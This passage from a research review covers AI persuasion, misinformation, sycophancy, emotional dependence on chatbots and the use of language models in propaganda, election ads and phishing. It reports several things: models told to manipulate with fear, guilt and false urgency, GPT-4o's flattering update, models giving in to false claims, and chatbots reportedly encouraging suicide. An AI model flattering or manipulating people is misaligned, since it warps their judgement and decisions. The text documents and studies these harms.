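*Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian, and found that the make-up of the training text and the form of the question affected resistance to disinformation more than a model's national origin did. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. Some developers now filter their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian-language material on subjects where Russian law suppresses opposing views, because the views that can still be published would make the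 state's position look like a consensus.

### Using models to correct false beliefs

The 2024 experiment dealt with familiar conspiracy theories, for which the training text contains years of rebuttals. Right after a shocking event, there are few facts to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested models within days of two such events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first study and 1,042 in the second, all held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked with a model that questioned those views, some read a list of the known facts, and a control group talked with a model about something else.

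Participants who talked with the model believed their own theories less than the control group did, by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after Kirk's death. Their belief was also 5.6 and 6.5 points lower than that of participants given a list of facts, so the conversation had an effect beyond that of the facts alone. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used less evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution, asked what would change the person's mind, and pointed to reliable sources.

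Lasting benefits are less certain. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the correcting model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. A planned follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, although belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower.

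### What decides whether a model informs or misleads

In a private conversation, people's own judgement only modestly favours true claims over false ones, because they can't check a dozen claims while reading. What they come to believe depends more on the model's instructions and whether it follows them. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further both towards the theories and away from them, while frequent users moved less. Political views made no reliable difference.

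Even when nobody is trying to mislead, a model's accuracy depends heavily on the sources it can find. NPR cites unpublished research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which AI tools gave more wrong answers when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Fact-checking articles in the training text could greatly improve their answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a related test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models were poor at predicting professional fact-checkers' verdicts, but did better when given selected evidence.

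Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims and got misinformation both before and after it published its own articles correcting them. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually do better if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources a second time.

The supply of reliable text also depends on money. Waight and colleagues point out that state media often publish without a paywall, while many good publishers are making their work harder to access. The imbalance is greatest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur web data studied, so a model that learns Uyghur from the web sees relatively little independent writing.

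## Manipulative tactics, flattery and emotional dependence

A conversation with a model can harm someone even if every statement in it is true. The model's replies may appeal to fear or guilt, or agree with the person so readily that they stop questioning their own judgement. Some people also come to depend on a chatbot for company, although nobody set out to persuade them of anything.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

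*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *process harm*, the damage that persuasion does to a person's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows if the persuasion works. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it exploits biases or misrepresents information. A fitness coach who shames a client about their body causes process harm even if the client gets fitter. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, so it causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, good arguments may convince a parent to cook a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

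AI companies' rules mostly target outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. This works in clear cases, but advice to count calories may help one person and harm another who is already underweight, and the developer can't know who will read it. Rules against manipulative tactics, such as false deadlines or invented threats, are easier to enforce because the tactics appear in the text regardless of their effect on the reader.

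Rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to tell apart in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. The coach may cite sound research and shame the client in the same conversation. Emotional appeals are also not always manipulative, since fear of a real danger can be a good reason to act.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues designed their trials of Gemini 3 Pro around this distinction. They ran nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

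In the policy experiments, participants gave their view of a national policy, and could then sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask for a financial adviser and stake a real £1 on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks, and could ask for a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The amounts were different in India. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

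Software assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- Participants read one-sided information cards and did not talk to a model.

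The researchers looked for eight tactics, which they call *manipulative cues*:

- appeals to guilt, including guilt about doing nothing;
- appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or make one up;
- "othering and maligning", which means running down an outside group or blaming it unfairly;
- casting doubt on what other people, institutions or the news media say;
- casting doubt on the person's own memory or judgement;
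- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

They measured belief changes on a scale from 0 to 100. A belief "flipped" if someone who had opposed the model's side crossed the midpoint. It was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table gives the share of participants whose beliefs flipped or were strengthened, calculated from the published counts.

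| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
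| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs there was 4.76, although the share of participants whose beliefs strengthened rose a little less than threefold. Actions changed less than beliefs, and the small differences in donations and in requests for advisers could be due to chance. These figures do not distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

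### Frequent tactics and successful ones

A model judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. The most common cues were fear, maligning and guilt.

The 8.8 per cent figure is more relevant to ordinary products, since a company might give a sales chatbot a goal without asking it to use manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users and found higher rates, of 64.5 and 22.3 per cent. When the model's only task was to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9 per cent. The model therefore seems more likely to use these tactics when it has a side to argue for.

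All these rates are approximate. The judge correctly classified about 95 per cent of clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched ordinary raters' labels on only 57 per cent of examples chosen to be difficult. The experts agreed with the judge more than with those raters, so part of the mismatch comes from people disagreeing about what counts as a guilt trip.

In the policy experiments, the model gave manipulative replies more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but the instruction made no detectable difference to what participants believed or did. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. The model may have used fear when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear backfires.

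The instruction to manipulate did increase belief change on three measures outside policy. It raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 42 to 49 per cent in finance and from 50 to 59 per cent in health, and the share of flipped beliefs in health from 41 to 55 per cent. The judge did not score those conversations, so it is unclear whether the manipulative cues explain the gains.

### Why the model did worse on health

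When given only a hidden goal, the model strengthened 50 per cent of beliefs about supplements, compared with 58 per cent for the cards. Participants also found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on health, rating its knowledge 2.8 out of 5 in this condition, compared with 4.3 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on medical subjects made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make the conversation dull.

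The cards are probably a larger part of the explanation. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they strengthened 58 per cent of beliefs, compared with 17 per cent for the finance cards. When told to manipulate, the model changed beliefs about as often on health as on policy. It looks weak on health mainly because it was compared with more persuasive cards. The result is therefore poor evidence that people are harder to influence about their health, particularly as the supplements were fictional and nobody had firm opinions about them.

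Results also varied between countries. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health they were more likely to sign up or pay, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Researchers would have missed this if they had measured only opinions or studied only Britain and America, where most persuasion trials have taken place.

### How training on approval produces flattery

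OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the model praised almost anything, though no one had instructed it to flatter them. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Whether such flattery counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Many philosophers require an intention to manipulate, which is absent when the flattery is an accident of training. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on a person's decisions, so unintended flattery can qualify.

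OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks it happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Suppose there are only two, quality $q$ and user approval $u$, and that approval has weight $w$:

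$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the weight on approval, $w$, is 0.2, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.74 to 0.66. If $w$ is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The order switches when $w$ is one third, so a modest change in the weight can reverse what the model learns, even while quality still counts for more than approval.

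The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The buttons' exact contribution is uncertain because several things changed at once, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The company tried the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since said that it will consider stopping a release because of a model's personality, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy.

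### Flattery and quarrels

The April update was an extreme case of something common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives more detail. One of its tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent. (The researchers had picked posts with a clear verdict, so the human figure is zero by construction, and an individual reader would not have agreed with every vote.)

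Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model, over eight rounds of messages. They randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic model or one adjusted to be less sycophantic. People who talked with the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain these results.

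Participants were randomly assigned, so the model's manner clearly caused the difference. Because everyone in the comparison received advice, it is less clear whether the flattering model hardened people's positions or the other model softened them.

The participants rated the flattering model's answers about 9 per cent better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports that they judged both kinds of reply about equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery. This is a problem for any company that trains models on users' ratings, because those ratings will favour the model that is worse for users' relationships.

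*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes training models on replies rewritten to sound caring and informal. The rewriting instructions required every fact to stay the same, but the models became less accurate and more sycophantic. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critical review, such training can raise error rates by 10 to 30 per cent. Liao and Sundar found that people trust a chatbot more when it is conversational, so a warmer model may make more mistakes and users may believe more of them.

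### Giving way to a mistaken user

Sycophancy can also affect answers about plain facts. University of Arizona News (2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations and argued with them more and more forcefully. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to end up affirming the falsehoods, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven gave way more easily on obscure subjects, for which they probably had less training text. Some accepted a statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. Marvin Slepian, the cardiologist who led the work, warns that someone relying on such a model for a serious decision would get an answer that depended on when they asked.

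Two of the study's measures are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not classify reliably. Four models, including GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when given a second chance, but a model that changed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would also get a perfect score. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

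A more recent test had a similar result. In QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026), a researcher describes asking five leading models about scenes that don't exist in well-known films and novels. The idea came from asking ChatGPT about a reference to Hitler in *Good Will Hunting*, which it confidently described although the film contains none. Models sometimes defended such inventions even when the researchers challenged them with facts. A user can thus accidentally lead a model to make a false claim and defend it.

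Flattery may be most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality, because a long conversation gives a model many chances to agree with them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports 56 conversations of 20 turns each, run to measure whether chatbots encourage or resist delusional and conspiratorial thinking. It also points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use. They usually test the model through its API, the interface for software developers, where it may behave differently.

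### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Most experiments on persuasion last minutes, while emotional dependence would take weeks or months to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Software assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about anything they liked, personal matters such as what they were grateful for, or impersonal ones such as the history of technology.

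The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after accounting for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much time people spent. Loneliness may lead people to turn to a chatbot as easily as the reverse, and a breakup in the second week might well make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

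On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

The comparison between voice and text is stronger evidence, but it also has a flaw. Among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. But people given the engaging voice chose to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users. Matching people on time therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which may make voice look more benign than it is.

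People assigned to discuss personal topics with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than people who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. An intimate subject is therefore not a reliable sign that someone is becoming attached.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, shows how misleading ordinary usage data can be. It used software to look for emotional content in millions of conversations without anyone reading them. In one sample of nearly 400,000, most kinds of emotional content were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and typing, typed conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted somewhat differently, but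 the most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The study also found that a small number of users accounted for much of the emotional use, so an average can look harmless while a few people are in difficulty.

### Companion chatbots and the loss of GPT-4o

Some chatbots are designed to be friends or partners. Replika and Character.AI are the best known, and Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with such companions as with ChatGPT. They also cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least for a while, and one in which a chatbot seems to have helped prevent suicides. In Phang and colleagues' survey, many ChatGPT users said the chatbot helped them cope with difficult situations.

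Other research on Replika describes users who felt the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to look after, and whose mental health suffered. In the four-week trial, people who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent on ChatGPT than others. They may have carried the habit over from the apps, or the apps may attract people who get attached easily.

The worst reported cases involve suicide. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who killed himself after talking for six weeks with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him, and several American lawsuits make similar allegations about GPT-4o. These cases are reason enough for safeguards, but we can't tell from them how often chatbots make a crisis worse or help someone through one.

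The reaction to GPT-4o's removal showed how attached users can become to a model. When GPT-5 replaced it, users complained, some of them because they found the new model flat and cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025. Its final removal from ChatGPT, on the day before Valentine's Day 2026, led to a campaign called #Keep4o. Some protesters had regarded GPT-4o as a romantic partner, while others missed its help with creative writing. OpenAI said most users had already moved to a newer model.

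The protests show that a company can cause distress by withdrawing a product, including one known to flatter its users. They don't show that GPT-4o had harmed these people, because people can miss something that was good for them, and the most attached users were the most likely to speak up. Phang and colleagues had seen a milder form of this distress in late 2024, when the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more likely than others to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them.

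## Use in propaganda, election campaigns and fraud

In the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read a model's text, but propagandists, election campaigns and fraudsters have to find their own readers. Language models have made text very cheap to produce but have helped much less with reaching readers, and the success of most documented campaigns has depended on their reach.

### What cheap text changes

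During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 people at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts and pages, published almost 1,000 items a week at its height (*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*). In December 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put Russian spending on troll farms in that election at more than a million dollars a month (Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*). These figures imply a cost of at least $230 an item. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of 1,000 personalised fraudulent emails at $10, or one cent each.

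This comparison exaggerates the saving. If 400 people publish 1,000 items a week, each produces only two or three, so much of the money probably paid for other work, such as running accounts and gathering followers. A propagandist with a language model still has to do most of that.

For fraud the arithmetic is simpler. If a message costs $c$ to write and send, succeeds with probability $p$ and brings in $v$ when it does, it pays when

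$$p \cdot v > c$$

If a successful fraud brings in $1,000, a message that costs $5 of someone's time has to work once in 200 attempts to break even, while a one-cent message has to work only once in 100,000. Criminals could already send the same email to millions of people for almost nothing. Language models make it just as cheap to write a different message for each person.

Language models also help people write in languages they don't know well. Interviews in Taiwan and India, reported in *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), suggested that AI's main benefit was efficiency in working across languages and formats. Deception was neither the main motive nor the main effect. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because this reduced their legal and reputational risks.

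Language models also make false identities easier to maintain. Before such models were available, Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site called the Inside Syria Media Center, with invented journalists who offered articles to real publications. According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), the scheme failed after the invented journalists began plagiarising each other and an editor asked about it. A model can write a fresh article every time, which removes plagiarism as a clue.

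Finally, both election campaigns and romance scammers now use chatbots to hold conversations in which a person previously had to write the replies.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns in 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two *influence operations* (organised, usually covert efforts to sway public opinion), one Russian and one Iranian. It described them in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and rated their impact on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. An operation scores 2 if it posts on several platforms without reaching genuine communities. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, most operations OpenAI has tracked score 1 or 2, but it gave the Russian one a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

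The Russian operation, which OpenAI called Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for and wrote most of its original material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for forged documents and the scripts of fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government would cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

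The operation achieved its widest reach through a deception that hardly needed AI. The operatives claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet repeated the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Some of those reports took credit for events the operatives had nothing to do with, so their claims of success need checking against outside evidence.

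AI was more useful to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets accepted.

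The same people used the same model to produce the articles and the comments. The obvious difference is that the articles appeared in places that already had readers. The ratings of 4 and 5 measure how far the stories spread, but nobody has measured whether the stories changed readers' opinions of Ukraine or the war.

### How earlier campaigns compare

OpenAI's first detailed report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. The operators produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have without the models, and some generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular. Very few genuine users joined in, and none of the operations scored above 2 on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations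 from 1 to 6.

In August 2026, OpenAI put another Russian operation at the lower end of category 3. It promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The institute's website looked scholarly because its operators had copied real scholarship. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, including one credited to a food scientist who had not written it. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write promotional posts, most of which got few views (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

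The rise in ratings from 2 to 5 in under two and a half years is weak evidence that better models are making propaganda more effective. The Peruvian episode depended on impersonating officials, and OpenAI thought both of the October operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI.

The published cases are also a poor sample. OpenAI can investigate only people who use its own models, and companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its examples are the most notable cases, not typical ones. One case shows how much a company may not see. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. They also described an effort with at least hundreds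 of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026)).

AI may have a bigger effect on who can run such operations. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial firm that sells influence to clients. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer this service.

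### Propaganda sites that adopted AI

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, allows a rare comparison of the same operation before and after it began using a language model. Until September 2023, its Russian-linked operators copied articles from other sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a political slant. The date is known because one article that day still carried a note naming the model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023.

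After the site adopted AI, its daily output was 2.4 times as high as before. Output had slowed in the two months before the change, so the researchers cautiously used the busier period before that as the baseline. They also surveyed readers, who found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators could have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

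Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. For each article, they estimated the share $p_i$ devoted to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two topics has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics. This does not necessarily mean that the site covered a wider range, since a site whose articles each covered a different single topic would score 0. Better evidence of a wider range is that the operators could now take stories from mainstream outlets such as Fox News and add the slant themselves, whereas before they had to copy from sites that already shared it.

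None of this measures readership. DC Weekly's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The operators had crafted that story carefully. Wack and colleagues think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look real.

For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets as part of a pro-Russian campaign. They found traces of a language model's instructions or other stray output in 238 articles (9 per cent), on 50 of the sites. One article still contained the model's checklist of ten instructions, with notes on how it had met each. The instructions included condemning President Macron, writing favourably about Putin and leaving out the names of other media.

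The propaganda was vaguer and more negative than articles in the mainstream French press, and 11 per cent of its sentences contained quotations, compared with 32 per cent in the press articles. The ban on naming other media may explain part of that gap. But Icard and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same shortage of sources in a propaganda collection from 2023, so a model told to write propaganda may just reproduce features typical of the genre.

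### The American midterms of 2026

Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 per cent of the ads. The total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections. The ratio is this large mainly because the 2024 total must have been only about $60,000.

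By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, backed by at least $137 million (Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). That averages over $600,000 an ad. The money paid for showing the ads, and although AI can make a video cheaper to produce, it doesn't lower the price of airtime. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much AI each ad contained.

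Campaigns often used AI to place an opponent beside an unpopular figure. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republican ads showed Democratic candidates with Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. More than 70 per cent of the AI videos carried no disclosure that AI was used (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). If that share applies to all 220, at least 154 had no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*) attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws.

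No one has yet shown how these ads affected votes. Researchers can't measure the effect from election results, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, and districts with many AI ads differ from those with few in other ways too. A campaign without AI would probably have run a conventional attack ad in the same slot, so the effect of using AI is the difference between the effects of the two ads. Political advertising as a whole probably shifts vote choices by less than a percentage point, so that difference may be too small to detect without a very large experiment. An undisclosed fake can still mislead viewers without changing their votes.

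Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but decided to use it so that more people would feel heard. The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

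Exchanging texts with voters is much closer than advertising to the conversations that shifted opinions in experiments, but a voter can ignore a text from a stranger. To know whether the texts won any votes, a campaign would need to measure their effect on everyone it texted, including people who ignored them (the intent-to-treat effect).

### Phishing and scams

*Phishing* means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In *spear phishing*, the message is written for a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 recruited participants.

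| Emails | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated with AI | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

If the groups were of equal size, each had about 25 people. The gap between the control emails and the rest is far too big to be due to chance. The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because with so few people either could be ahead by more than 20 percentage points. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a larger study that supports the tie. In that study, of 9,000 people at a university, a model's emails, made to look internal, worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

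*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that between about 9 and 20 per cent of people usually fall for simulated phishing, so the 54 per cent is unusually high. Even after someone clicks, a bank or a suspicious colleague may still stop the fraud. The trials matter because a model matched skilled writers for about a cent a message, so criminals can now send personal emails to people who were never worth an expert's time.

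Romance scammers have used models in similar ways. In February 2026 OpenAI described a network, very probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the first enquiries. People then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and pressed the men for larger and larger payments. The scammers' records suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either number. It thought paid social media advertisements were a key reason the network found victims.

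A second network, also very likely Cambodian, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and offered to recover the money for a fee. Its members used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims.

The Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. That total does not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not, and doing so reliably would be hard because victims seldom know who or what wrote the messages. Scams with cloned voices are even harder to count, because someone who took a frightening call from a supposed relative rarely has a recording and may not be able to tell a cloned voice from a stranger crying on a bad line.

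### The forecast of 2022

In his December 2022 article, Marcus warned that language models were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation". He argued that they had reduced the cost of producing disinformation to nearly zero, and that propagandists would use them to fill social media and build fake websites in unprecedented numbers. He said the models' errors would not matter, because a propagandist who wants to confuse people doesn't need a consistent story.

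He was right that the amount of machine-written text would grow enormously. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It is probably much higher among new pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, that found some AI content in 74 per cent of 900,000 new pages. The two figures are compatible because much of the web is older than ChatGPT.

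There is no comparable figure for social media as a whole. Outsiders cannot crawl most of it, and short posts contain little text for detection software to analyze.

Machine-written text can also be accurate. The web estimate counts shops' product descriptions and honest articles edited with a chatbot, as well as the 84 French propaganda sites. It therefore confirms that the web contains a large amount of machine-written text, but the flood of misinformation that Marcus predicted remains unmeasured.

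### Why volume is not exposure

A false article can mislead only people who encounter it, directly or through someone else. Suppose a propaganda site publishes 100 articles a week and each gets 20 readers, for a total of 2,000 readings. If the operators use AI to publish 240 articles a week, but the site's visitors and the time they spend reading stay the same, there are still 2,000 readings, or about eight per article. A single story that a politician passes on to 100,000 people gets roughly as many readings as the whole site does in a year.

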